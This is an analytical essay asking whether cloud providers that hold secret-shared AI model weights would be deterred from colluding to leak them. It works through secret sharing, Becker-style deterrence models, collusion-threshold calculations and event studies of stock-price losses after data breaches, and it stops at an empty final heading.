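# Would a cloud provider lose enough from leaking AI model weights to be deterred?

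## Why hosts that share model weights must not collude

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces. To answer a user, a computer multiplies the input by these numbers, layer after layer, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The largest models of 2025 had hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

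Developers mostly keep their weights on computers that cloud providers own. To avoid trusting any single provider, a developer can split the weights among several, so that no provider can learn anything about them from its own piece. This works only while the providers don't combine their pieces. Cryptographers usually assume they won't, often on the grounds that a provider caught leaking a customer's secrets would lose more than it gained. We can test whether this is true for AI weights using evidence on stock prices, lost customers, fines and lawsuits.

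### Weights on other firms' machines

A machine that runs a model in the ordinary way needs full access to its weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, and few developers own enough machines. Drawing on Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Its three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the few largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers. It has also signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing. The three hyperscalers sell AI products that compete with Anthropic's, but they also own stakes in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic plans data centers of its own, but it will lease them, and outside partners will manage them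 from day to day.

Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that these models run in accounts their developers cannot access. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues more generally that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing suppliers. That premise is hard to dispute, whether or not one accepts the post's further claim that Anthropic is breaking its own security policy.

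A leak would also be permanent. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organization RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The news stories it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral. RAND adds that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it has no value. A thief avoids the cost of training, which estimates cited by RAND put at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief pays only to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, but might work that out from the structure of the weights.

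One hardware defense is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's own operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic build their design around it. The developer must still rely on the cloud provider to keep the hardware's signing keys safe, and the provider has the machine in its building. *TEEBFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025), a study of what it would cost cloud providers to collude, cautiously assumes that physical access is enough to extract the secrets. Splitting the weights avoids this problem because no single building then contains all of them.

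### How secret sharing works

Cryptographers call such a split secret sharing. Suppose one weight is 42 and all arithmetic wraps around from 999 to 0, like a three-digit odometer. The developer draws a random number, say 871, and gives it to host A. Host B gets 42 minus 871, which is −829 and wraps around to 171. Adding the two shares gives 1,042, which wraps around to 42.

Host B learns nothing from its 171. For every secret between 0 and 999, exactly one value of A's share would fit, and A's share was drawn at random, so all thousand secrets remain equally likely no matter how much computing power B has. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) applies the same split to BERT, an early language model from Google. One share comes from a random seed, and the other is the value minus that share.

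The hosts can compute with the number without ever reassembling it. If the input is 3, host A multiplies its share by 3 and gets 2,613, or 613 on the odometer. Host B gets 513. The two results add up to 1,126, which shows as 126, and that is 3 times 42. A language model is largely a very long series of these multiplications and additions. For other steps, and for secret inputs, the hosts must exchange masked intermediate values, and *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) notes that the large matrices of language models magnify this overhead. The BERT system reduced the overhead by shrinking every weight to a single bit. Making the computation faster would not change the hosts' incentives much.

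With plain addition every share is necessary, so a power cut at one host stops the whole service. A scheme by the cryptographer Adi Shamir relaxes this. For example, in the line 42 + 5x, 42 is the secret and the slope 5 is chosen at random. The first host gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 47, the second gets 52 and the third gets 57. Any two hosts can draw the line and find its height at x = 0, which is the secret. The first two would calculate the slope as 52 − 47 = 5 and the secret as 47 − 5 = 42. A host with only one point can draw a line through it to any secret. Real systems use odometer arithmetic here too. A curve with more bends takes more points to determine, so the developer can choose the threshold K, the number of the n hosts whose shares are enough to rebuild the secret.

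Shamis and colleagues use a simple majority, three hosts out of five. Two hosts can then fail without stopping the service, but three that collude can steal the weights.

Hosts learn nothing about the secret from their shares until enough of them collude to reach the threshold, at which point they can recover all of it. The two hosts in the example above need only two subtractions, one for the slope and one for the secret, which they can do on a laptop. Copying a share leaves the original in place, so the service keeps running and the developer notices nothing. Technical checks on the hosts' work do not help much. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) gives clients a mathematical test that catches a server returning false results, but two servers that return correct results and compare their shares in private would pass it.

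### The non-collusion assumption

So the designers of these systems assume that the hosts will not pool their shares. *FuseFSS* (2026), a method for running language models on shared data, describes "two non-colluding servers" as the common setting and allows for at most one corrupt server. *P²RAG* (2026), a system for searching private databases, assumes that the servers exchange only what the protocol requires. Its defense of this assumption goes back to a 2011 Microsoft statement that collusion might be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or contrary to the parties' business interests. Li and Zhang suggest AWS and Microsoft's Azure as the two servers, since two independent companies are unlikely to collude.

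*MORSE* (2024) argues on economic grounds that a cloud provider that shows its shares to another hands a competitor proof of a data leak. The competitor can then bring a case under privacy law and take the first provider's customers. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition scheme, gives nearly the same reason and concludes that collusion between rival providers is unrealistic. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) makes the related argument that cloud providers have economic and reputational reasons to follow the protocols they deploy. Each paper makes its argument in a sentence or a short paragraph and gives no dollar figure.

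The argument about evidence works well when a host proposes collusion to an honest rival. It is weaker when both hosts want the money, because each then holds proof against the other that it cannot use without exposing itself.

Rivalry may also deter collusion less among hosts of AI weights than it does elsewhere. *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019), which concerns the public logs of website security certificates, calls two non-colluding servers "perhaps unrealistic in many domains". It defends the assumption for certificate logs because companies such as Google and Symantec would give up a commercial advantage by sharing the data they had collected. A host of split weights would give up no such advantage by passing its share to a rival, because the share belongs to a customer and is worthless alone. The hyperscalers that have invested in Anthropic do have a reason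 not to collude, since a leak would reduce the value of their investment. A host without a stake lacks that reason, so its main remaining deterrent is the fear of being caught.

### What a host has to weigh

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard rule for this in 1968: a penalty deters an offense when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, is at least as large as the gain. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, apply the rule to committees that jointly hold a decryption key for a blockchain. For split weights it needs three quantities. The prize is what the colluding hosts gain together. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone discovers the leak and traces it to them. The sanction, F, is everything a host loses if that happens. If K hosts divide the prize equally, a host colludes only if

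prize ÷ K > p × F.

Consider a case in which any three of five hosts can together rebuild the weights; the other figures here are invented. Each host would lose $40 billion if exposed, and the chance of exposure is 25%, so each colluder expects to lose $10 billion. If three colluders split a $24 billion prize equally, each gets $8 billion, which is too little to justify the risk. A $45 billion prize would give each of them $15 billion, enough to make collusion worthwhile. The break-even prize is $30 billion, or $15 billion if the chance of exposure is halved.

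Hosts are rarely the same size, and Shamis and colleagues show that a conspiracy would form among those with the least to lose. Suppose one of the three colluders is a small provider with a sanction of $4 billion, and so an expected loss of $1 billion. If the hosts can divide the money as they please, the break-even prize drops to $21 billion, the sum of their expected losses ($10 billion, $10 billion and $1 billion). With three small providers it would be $3 billion. Adding two hyperscalers to a group of three small hosts does not improve security if the small hosts can still meet the threshold without them.

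The rule treats a firm as indifferent between a sure loss of $10 billion and a one-in-four chance of losing $40 billion. A smaler expected penalty would deter a cautious board, while a desperate one would need a larger penalty. The rule also assumes that the hosts keep the prize after exposure, which seems the safer assumption when a buyer has already paid. The prize has to include everything the copy earns for as long as it is useful because, as Lin and colleagues stress, the continuing gains from a single leak can exceed any fixed penalty. The price a copy of a frontier model would fetch is very uncertain.

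### Adding up the sanction

Shamis and colleagues list what a large provider stands to lose: market value, fines and legal settlements, customers, cheaper financing, and the cost of repairs and audits. Damages paid to the developer belong on the list too. A contract could also put a deposit at risk. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) proposes policing cloud providers with automated contracts, under which each provider pays a deposit and forfeits it if the client catches it cheating.

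Adding all these losses together would count some of them twice. A company's market value is what investors think its future profits are worth, so bad news lowers it by their estimate of everything the news will cost. Suppose a host's market value drops by $20 billion on the day of exposure. Investors expect $3 billion in fines and damages, $1 billion in repairs and $7 billion in lost profit from departing customers, and the other $9 billion reflects vaguer fears about future business. The shareholders' total loss is $20 billion. Adding the fines, repairs and lost profit to it would give $31 billion and count $11 billion twice. The reputational loss, meaning the fall in value beyond fines, settlements and repair costs, is $16 billion, which already includes the lost profit from departing customers.

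Costs add to the loss already reflected in the share-price fall only if investors did not expect them. If a court later awards $2 billion more than investors expected, that $2 billion is a new loss. Shamis and colleagues avoid double counting in their own calculation by listing the other costs but basing the size of the sanction on the share-price fall alone.

A harder problem is that nearly all the evidence on such losses comes from companies that were hacked, whereas a colluding host has chosen to betray a customer. Shamis and colleagues call the breaches behind their figures "innocent" and expect deliberate collusion to do a host more harm, through both lost reputation and criminal liability, including prison. That is plausible, and it would make the breach figures a lower bound, but it isn't certain. Many well-known breaches exposed the personal data of millions of people, while leaked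 weights would belong to one corporate customer, and a cloud provider's other clients might not think they were at risk too. Breach studies also can't be used to estimate how often colluding hosts would escape detection, because such hosts would try to hide what they had done and every company in those studies made the news.

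## Models that weigh a leak's payoff against its penalty

The rule that a host colludes when its share of the prize exceeds p × F applies the model in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker argued that offenders need not differ from other people in their basic motives. They commit an offense when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and money. If the offense brings in Y, the punishment costs the equivalent of f, and the chance of conviction is p, then the offender gains Y − p × f on average. In this formula, a convicted offender keeps Y but loses f.

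An offender who cares only about this average is equally deterred if the chance of conviction halves and the penalty doubles. Becker concluded that a government could save on police and courts by catching few offenders and punishing them heavily. This approach is limited for companies, because a host cannot lose more than it is worth. If a host is worth $50 billion and its share of the payoff is $5 billion, no penalty on the firm will deter it once the chance of exposure falls below 10%.

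Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a heavier penalty than to a higher chance of conviction, and the reverse is true of those who like risk. Becker cites evidence on seven felonies, including robbery and burglary, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. That would mean those offenders like risk, but we can infer little from this about the boards of cloud companies.

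### Deposits that set two clouds against each other

A client can avoid estimating the penalty by writing it into a contract. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* does this for a client who pays two clouds to perform the same calculation and compares their answers. Both clouds could skip the work and send the same made-up answer, so each pays a deposit. If the answers differ, an arbiter redoes the calculation, and a cloud that cheated loses its deposit, part of which goes to the honest cloud. The deposit has to exceed the cost of the work plus the arbiter's fee.

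Suppose a client pays each of two clouds $12 for work that costs $10 to do, the arbiter charges $30 and each cloud's deposit is $50. If both are honest, they earn $2 each, and if they agree on a false answer, they earn $12 each. But a cloud that agrees to cheat and then sends the right answer earns $22, which is its ordinary $2 plus the $20 left from its partner's deposit after the arbiter's fee. Each cloud knows the other could gain by betraying it, so neither cheats.

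The clouds could restore their pact with a secret contract. The ringleader pays the other cloud a bribe of less than $10, since a larger bribe would make honest work cheaper than colluding. Both also put up a second deposit, which a cloud loses if it breaks the pact. With a bribe of $5, this deposit has to exceed $67. The client can respond with an amnesty that repays the losses of the first cloud to report the pact and adds a reward. The bribed cloud then earns $27 by reporting the pact and $17 by keeping it, so a ringleader who foresees this never proposes the pact.

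The scheme protects the correctness of the results but not confidentiality. This is a serious limit here because a leak produces no false answer for the arbiter to find. The scheme also leaves out payments from third parties, such as a bribe from the client's rival, and its remedy for such bribes is a larger deposit. A buyer of stolen weights is such a third party, so deterring a sale would require raising the deposit from roughly the price of a computing job to more than a host's share of the prize.

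The amnesty applies better here, since a developer could promise not to sue the first colluding host that came forward with proof against the others. But the developer could not promise immunity from prosecution or stop customers from leaving.

### A bound for five cloud providers

No developer is known to hold deposits of that size, so the penalty has to come from the losses a host would suffer anyway if the leak were exposed. Shamis and colleagues estimate such losses from those that follow data breaches. They study a blockchain service that runs inside sealed processors at several cloud providers, and ask how much value it can protect before the providers would gain by breaking in together.

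In this model, the coalition would consist of the K providers with the smallest sanctions. If they split the prize equally, the member with the largest sanction, called the binding member, is the hardest to persuade, and any deal it accepts will also suit the others. With five providers and a threshold of K = 3, the binding member is the provider with the third-smallest sanction.

Next comes detection. Each colluder has its own chance q of giving the plot away, and the plot stays secret only if nobody does. For m colluders the detection probability is

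p = 1 − (1 − q)^m.

If q is 5.3%, three colluders run a 15% risk. Recruiting is also dangerous, since a failed attempt already exposes K − 1 members. With three colluders, the risk from recruiting alone is about 10%.

The prize is usually smaller than V, the total value that the system protects. Shamis and colleagues give the example of a group that can secretly read upcoming stock trades. The group can profit only from trades that take place before somebody becomes suspicious or closes the security gap. Shamis and colleagues write the prize as β × V, where β is the fraction of V that the colluders can extract before then.

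A colluder receives its share only if the plot stays secret, and it suffers the sanction if the plot comes out. When all K members take part, collusion pays if

(1 − p) × βV ÷ K ≥ p × F,

where F is the binding member's sanction.

Even when this condition holds, everyone staying out is also stable, because a provider that tries alone runs a risk and can't reach the threshold. Shamis and colleagues find that this mutual caution would not protect the system. They assume that each provider has a slightly imprecise view of how favorable the conditions are. As the imprecision shrinks, the providers almost certainly collude whenever they would gain from it.

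Rearranging the condition gives the largest value the system can safely protect:

safe value = (K × p × F) ÷ ((1 − p) × β).

Shamis and colleagues base the sanction on a company worth $1.8 trillion and assume that exposure would cost it 7.5% of its market value, or $135 billion. They take a p of 15% from research on price-fixing cartels and set β at 6%. With a threshold of three out of five, the safe value is (3 × 0.15 × $135 billion) ÷ (0.85 × 0.06), or about $1.19 trillion.

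They also vary the inputs one at a time. Lowering p to 5% reduces the safe value to about $355 billion, and raising p to 20% gives $1.69 trillion. A β of 3% gives $2.38 trillion, and a β of 10% gives $715 billion. From these figures, they suggest that collusion may not be profitable even against a system that protects a trillion dollars.

### Problems with the trillion-dollar figure

The 7.5% figure is too weakly supported for its role in the calculation. Shamis and colleagues cite a *Harvard Business Review* article for it, *The Devastating Business Impacts of a Cyber Breach* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The article gives 7.5% as the average fall in a public company's stock after a data breach, with a mean loss of $5.4 billion and an average recovery time of 46 days. For the 7.5%, it links to a news story and presents no study of its own.

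The same 7.5% and 46 days appear in an announcement by Bitglass, which sells cloud security products. Bitglass examined the three largest breaches of public companies in each of three years, including those at Yahoo, Equifax and Marriott. It put the average loss in market value at $742 million, excluding Facebook, which lost $43 billion. Including Facebook raises the average for the nine breaches to $5.4 billion, the figure in the article. So the 7.5% almost certainly describes these nine breaches, which Bitglass picked because they were the largest.

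A percentage from nine such cases may not carry over to a hyperscaler. The $135 billion is about 180 times the average loss in the eight smaller cases and three times Facebook's. Equifax's main business was keeping people's credit records, so the breach affected most of what it sold. Amazon also has a huge retail business that a leak from its data centers might barely affect. The 46-day recovery also casts doubt on the estimate, since a board that looked more than two months ahead might expect a smaller loss. The recovery isn't decisive evidence, though, because a rising market can return a stock to its old price even if the damage remains.

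As further support, Shamis and colleagues mention a one-day, cloud-related fall of about $90 billion in Amazon's market value. RTÉ's *Amazon shares drop as cloud growth, sales forecast lag* attributes a fall of that size to slow cloud growth and a disappointing forecast for the next quarter. The fall shows that investors care a great deal about Amazon's cloud profits, but their reaction to Amazon betraying a cloud customer would depend on how many other customers left.

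The baseline also uses the wrong sanction for the binding member. The $135 billion is the loss of a top-ranked firm, but by the paper's own argument the binding member is the third-ranked of five providers. Elsewhere, Shamis and colleagues assume that sanctions follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest is half the largest, the third-largest a third, and so on. The five sanctions would then be $135 billion, $67.5 billion, $45 billion, about $34 billion and $27 billion. Using $45 billion lowers the safe value from $1.19 trillion to about $397 billion. The original figure would be right for five hosts of equal size, and might be nearly right if a developer chose only hyperscalers, but it would be far too high for a group that included three small providers.

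The condition also assumes that colluders who are caught lose the gain as well as paying the penalty. Cochinescu (2026) works out both cases in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a proposal for catching false records in supply chains. If k parties share a gain g and lose it on detection, each must stand to lose more than g(1 − p) ÷ (kp), where p is the probability of detection. If they keep the gain, each must stand to lose more than g ÷ (kp). Cochinescu recommends designing for the second case when the fraud is complete before anyone notices, for example when a buyer has already installed and paid for a counterfeit part. A sale of weights is similar, because a court might seize the payment but could not undo months of profitable use. At a detection probability of 50%, this correction doubles the required penalty. At 15% it matters much less, and the trillion-dollar baseline falls only to $1.01 trillion.

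β needs the largest correction. Shamis and colleagues base their 6% partly on how quickly stocks change hands and how long intruders typically stay undetected. Both limit what a group can earn by reading secret trades, because the group has to keep its access and wait for trades. Hosts that pool their shares of a model's weights have the whole file within moments, and can run the model for years even if they lose access the next day. For weights, it is simpler to drop V and β and calculate the largest prize that the sanctions can outweigh. In the baseline, that is 6% of $1.19 trillion, or about $71 billion. With the third-ranked firm's sanction and a prize that colluders keep, it would be about $20 billion, before any change to the 7.5% or the 15%.

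Dividing by K also assumes that the colluders share a single fixed gain. Cochinescu points out that adding colluders makes each one easier to deter only in that case. Three hosts that sell one copy to one buyer share a gain, but if each keeps a copy to improve its own products, each may gain nearly as much as a lone thief would, although they would also compete with one another. The group's total gain is then larger, and a higher threshold adds less protection than the formula suggests.

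Colluders can also reduce p by covering for one another. The formula for p treats their chances of exposure as independent, so every additional colluder makes detection more likely. Independence is a reasonable assumption for careless talk by employees, but less so when the main risk is that a stolen model turns up somewhere, because that single event would put all the colluders under suspicion.

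### When one leak keeps paying

Shamis and colleagues assume that colluders extract their gains during a short window. Lin and colleagues consider a single leak that keeps producing gains. In their main example, a committee holds the key to encrypted blockchain transactions, and a trader who reads these early can profit by trading ahead of them. If the committee sells the key once, the buyer may be able to read every later batch of transactions.

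They divide time into rounds. Let v_r be what early access to round r is worth to the colluders, and let δ be the present value of a dollar that arrives one round later. A leak in round t opens a set of rounds, R(t), and is worth

Λ(t) = the sum of δ^(r − t) × v_r over all rounds r in R(t).

Their theorem is that a penalty deters the colluders if and only if it is at least Λ(t) for every round t in which they could leak. If detection is uncertain and the colluders are indifferent to risk, the effective penalty is the probability of exposure times the resulting loss, as in Becker's rule. The colluders keep their gains even if they are exposed.

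The proof makes the simplifying assumption that a leak becomes public and ends the colluders' role in the service, so they can leak only once and only have to decide when. Leaking is never profitable if the penalty covers the value of a leak in every round, but if it falls short in even one round, the colluders can behave honestly until that round and then leak.

When a leak opens only its own round, the theorem reduces to Becker's comparison of one gain with one penalty. When it opens every later round forever, and each round is worth the same amount v, the leak is worth v + δv + δ²v + ..., or v ÷ (1 − δ). In an example from the paper, each round is worth $50,000 and δ is 0.95. Deterring a single-use leak then takes a penalty of $50,000, while deterring a leak that never expires takes $1 million. If the committee changes its key so that a leak reaches only four rounds, about $185,000 is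 enough. A fine of $500,000 with a 40% chance of tracing the leakers has an expected value of $200,000. That easily deters the single-use leak and narrowly deters the four-round leak, but it is only a fifth of the penalty needed to deter the permanent one.

Without discounting, deterring a leak that can be reused over T rounds of equal value takes a penalty T times as large as deterring a single-use leak, so no fixed penalty is enough if T can grow without limit. The paper's only real-world amounts come from trading attacks on the Ethereum blockchain, where the median profit was $24, so they can't be used to estimate what model weights are worth.

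Copied weights are a reusable leak. A committee can replace its key so that the old one can't decrypt new messages, but a developer can't disable a stolen model this way, because the file contains everything needed to answer future questions. Giving the hosts new shares of the same weights helps only against a thief who has collected fewer than K of the old shares, since K shares are enough to rebuild the file.

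A stolen model loses value as better models appear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns its users $1 billion in the first quarter and that a dollar one quarter later is worth 98 cents today. The stolen model would be worth $50 billion if its earnings never fell, but about $4.6 billion if they fell by 20% every quarter. The penalty needed to deter a leak therefore depends heavily on how quickly models go out of date.

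New models could also give the colluders new opportunities. Lin and colleagues assume that leakers lose their place, but hosts whose leak stays secret would receive shares of the next model and could steal it too. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the keys would no longer limit a coalition's gains if it could keep leaking and pay only once. Something similar may apply to reputation, because a host exposed after leaking three models has profited from three leaks but loses its reputation only once. But each further leak also adds another chance of discovery.

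Long use also leaves more evidence. In one extension of the model, each round in which the buyer uses the leak carries a new chance that someone traces it, and the leakers incur the penalty once, the first time this happens. With a 5% chance per round and a δ of 0.95, the expected penalty over an unlimited period is 51% of the full loss, compared with 5% for a single round. A stolen model that serves the public might well create such evidence, but one that a company or government ran privately would create much less. And since the expected penalty can never exceed the full loss, gains that grow without limit will eventually exceed it. Lin and colleagues show that deterrence holds even under very long reuse if the liability grows with every round of use. Unlike a one-time fall in a host's stock price, damages that a court calculated from the thief's continuing profits would grow this way,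 at least if the developer could prove them.

### Whose penalties count

The two papers also differ on how colluding hosts decide. Shamis and colleagues assume an equal split, so the deal fails if any member refuses its share. Lin and colleagues let the colluders divide the money as they like and treat them as a single player whose penalty is the sum of its members' penalties.

The two approaches agree when sanctions are equal, but the second gives less protection when they differ. The three smallest sanctions in the Zipf example are $45 billion, about $34 billion and $27 billion. Under an equal split, the prize must give each of the three what the binding member demands, so the relevant total is three times $45 billion, or $135 billion. If the binding member can take a larger share, the total is only the sum of the three sanctions, about $106 billion. Flexible division lowers the break-even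 prize here by a little over a fifth.

Companies willing to steal together would presumably also be willing to bargain over the proceeds. But they would have to explain a payment of billions between rivals in their accounts, and investigators could find it. The real figure probably lies between the two, and a cautious developer should use the sum.

Deposits alone would probably be too small to deter a leak. Lin and colleagues find that deposits deter every coalition only if the combined deposits of each group large enough to leak at least equal the value of the leak. Suppose a leak is worth $30 billion and any three of five hosts can rebuild the weights. Each host would need to face an expected loss of $10 billion. If a leak had a 15% chance of being exposed, each host would have to deposit about $67 billion, or about $333 billion in all. A cloud contract is unlikely to require deposits that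 large, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the market value a host would lose if the leak were exposed.

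## Stock-price studies of companies that suffered breaches

The closest evidence on how much market value a host would lose comes from companies that announced a breach. Because stocks move every day for many reasons, researchers use event studies, which try to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else. Most of the average losses researchers have found this way are around 1% of a company's value or less, far below the 7.5% that Shamis and colleagues assumed.

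### How an event study works

Researchers usually take about a year of daily prices from before the announcement and estimate how the company's stock normally moves with the market. In the market model, for which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the formula,

expected return = α + β × market return.

Here β is the percentage by which the stock tends to move when the market moves 1%, and α is its average return on days when the market is flat. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

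Suppose a company is worth $200 billion, and its past prices give an α of 0.02% and a β of 1.2. It announces a breach on day 0.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.50% | +0.62% | +0.42% | −0.20% |
| 0 | −0.50% | −0.58% | −2.38% | −1.80% |
| +1 | +1.00% | +1.22% | +1.72% | +0.50% |

The abnormal returns add up to a cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −1.5%, and 1.5% of $200 billion is $3 billion. The actual returns add up to a fall of only 0.24%, because the market rose over the same three days, which offset most of the loss. The window starts a day before the announcement in case the news leaked, and ends a day after it because some companies announce after trading closes.

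One company's CAR is weak evidence of a breach's effect, since other news may have reached investors on the same day. Researchers therefore average the CARs of many companies and test whether chance could explain the average. They divide the average by its standard error (the standard deviation of the individual CARs divided by the square root of the number of companies) to get a t-statistic. If the t-statistic is above about 2 or below about -2, chance alone would produce an average at least this far from zero less than about one time in twenty, and researchers call the result statistically significant.

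*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) covers 54 incidents that companies reported to the US securities regulator as material, meaning important to investors. The average stock return over seven days was −3.07%, with a standard deviation of 9.36%. The standard error is 9.36% ÷ √54, or 1.27%, and the t-statistic is −2.41. Market movements may account for part of the average return.

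### Which breaches investors react to

Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) were the first to apply this method to security breaches. They studied newspaper-reported breaches at US public companies and found only limited evidence that stocks fell overall. The drop was highly statistically significant when someone had gained unauthorized access to confidential data, but not for other breaches. Model weights are confidential, so this suggests investors might care about a leak.

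Later work suggests that losses are concentrated in a narrower category, attacks that expose financial information. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) examines attacks in which hackers took personal information from US companies. The average CAR over three days was −0.84% across 165 attacks. It was −1.09% for the 118 attacks in which hackers took financial information, such as Social Security or credit card numbers. For the other 47, it was −0.23%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

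The two groups' averages differ by 0.85 percentage points, but Kamiya and colleagues tested the difference directly and could not rule out chance. The gap grows to 1.8 points and becomes statistically significant once they account for other differences between the companies, such as size and age, so the type of data probably does matter.

Investors barely reacted to the 47 attacks in which hackers took no financial data, and a leak of model weights would not expose anyone's bank details either. But the hackers in those attacks took other personal information, so the results don't show how investors would react to the theft of a corporate customer's most valuable secret.

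### How much of the loss is reputational

Kamiya and colleagues also compared the fall in companies' market value with the attacks' direct costs. They selected 75 attacks that were followed by a negative cumulative abnormal return (CAR). Together the companies lost $104 billion in market value, while investigations, repairs, legal penalties and fines came to about $1.2 billion. By this measure, about 99% of the loss was reputational.

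That share is too high because Kamiya and colleagues had cost figures for only 21 of the 75 attacks and counted the costs of the other 54 as zero in their total. For the 21 attacks alone, they put the reputational share at 93%.

Choosing only attacks with a negative CAR also inflates the average loss, because it keeps the stocks that fell by chance and drops those that rose by chance. In an earlier version of the study, *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (2018), the average company was worth about $58 billion. A 2% move over three days is normal for a stock, and for a company that size it amounts to almost $1.2 billion. The average loss among the 21 attacks was also a little under $1.2 billion, so chance could explain much of it.

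A fairer comparison includes the attacks after which the stock rose. In the earlier version, the average loss across all attacks was $439 million, while the known direct costs average about $57 million for each of the 21 attacks. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it still suggests that almost 90% of the loss is reputational. If so, fines and repair bills would be a small part of a host's loss, at least after an ordinary breach.

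In the published study, the loss beyond direct costs was smaller at companies whose boards had paid more attention to risk management before the attack. This suggests that investors punish a company more when it seems to be at fault, and they might punish a host even more for leaking weights on purpose. The inference about deliberate leaks is weaker, though, because carelessness is very different from dishonesty.

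### Could the average loss be chance?

Many event studies may have overstated the certainty of their results. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues (2025) narrowed 106,248 newswire headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average three-day CAR was −0.89% when they compared each stock with its own average return, and −0.74% under a three-factor model, which allows for market movements and for differences in how small companies and cheaply priced companies perform. Both figures are close to those in earlier studies.

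The ordinary test treats every incident as independent evidence. But companies that suffer breaches tend to resemble one another, and most of those in this sample were technology companies. If news unrelated to the breaches moves several of their stocks together, the sample contains fewer independent observations than incidents. Maréchal and colleagues therefore increase the standard error to account for this correlation.

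The average correlation between the companies' unexplained returns was only 0.012, but with 100 companies the correction would multiply the standard error by √(1 + 99 × 0.012), or about 1.5. This may be too strict, because the correction makes most sense when many companies face the same event on the same day, and these incidents were spread over about a decade.

The second correction accounts for stock prices varying more after news. After a breach, some stocks fall sharply and others rise because investors had feared something worse. If researchers judge the average price move by how much stocks vary on quiet days, they will mistake some of this extra variation for a real effect. Maréchal and colleagues instead measure the spread around the incidents themselves. Their results imply that it was about 1.7 times as wide as usual under the three-factor model.

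They could apply the corrections fully to 126 of the incidents, which had an average CAR of −0.84% under that model. The ordinary t-statistic is −2.58. Correcting for the connections between companies reduces it to −2.10, which is still significant, but making both corrections reduces it to −1.23, which is not. For the −0.89% average in the full sample, the t-statistic shrinks from −1.95 to −0.16.

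An average of −0.84% with a t-statistic of −1.23 is compatible, very roughly, with anything from a gain of 0.5% to a loss of 2.2%, so it doesn't prove that breaches are harmless. But a developer that relied on a loss of just under 1% to deter its hosts could not be confident that the loss was real.

Data breaches appear to be an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. However, Maréchal and colleagues tested this result with ordinary t-statistics, without the two corrections that had removed the overall effect. In the full sample, it is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard that an incident type with no effect would meet by chance one time in ten. They tested eleven types of incident, so if none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would meet that standard. The result is more believable than this suggests,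 because Campbell and colleagues had already found a stronger reaction to breaches of confidential data.

### From percentages to dollars

The average loss of $1.9 billion is much more than a typical company loses, because a few very valuable companies raise the average. The median loss from a data breach in the same study was $105 million. A 1.3% loss comes to $1.9 billion for a company worth about $148 billion, and to $105 million for one worth about $8 billion.

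*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examined 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. It found an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −0.30% over three days. The paper multiplied this by the companies' average market value, $206.2 billion, to get an average loss of $619 million.

Multiplying the average CAR by the average company value works only if large and small companies lose about the same percentage. Suppose a $400 billion company loses nothing and a $10 billion company loses 0.6%, or $60 million. Their average CAR is −0.3% and their average value is $205 billion, so the multiplication gives an average loss of $615 million, while the true average is $30 million.

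Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's results suggest the problem is real. In attacks that received wide media coverage, the smaller half of the companies lost 0.79% over three days, while the larger half lost 0.06%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the pessimistic end of the statistical range for the larger companies is a loss of about 0.34%, or about $6 billion for a company worth $1.8 trillion, the size Shamis and colleagues used.

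The evidence on company size is conflicting, though. Tosun (2021), in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found that larger companies' stocks fell more on the day after the announcement. Tosun's sample is much smaller but contains only breaches the companies had officially confirmed. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali instead counted news reports, including many about companies that had been attacked before.

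Some of their other comparisons suggest that a host caught leaking weights would lose more than the average. A company's first attack cost it 0.79%, compared with 0.14% for later ones. Attacks reported in widely read media cost 0.41%, compared with 0.05% for those reported in less prominent media. Companies with above-average privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more than others, perhaps because investors had trusted them more. A hyperscaler's part in a leak would certainly get wide coverage, and cloud providers sell their services partly on security. But these effects overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the loss.

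### How long the loss lasts

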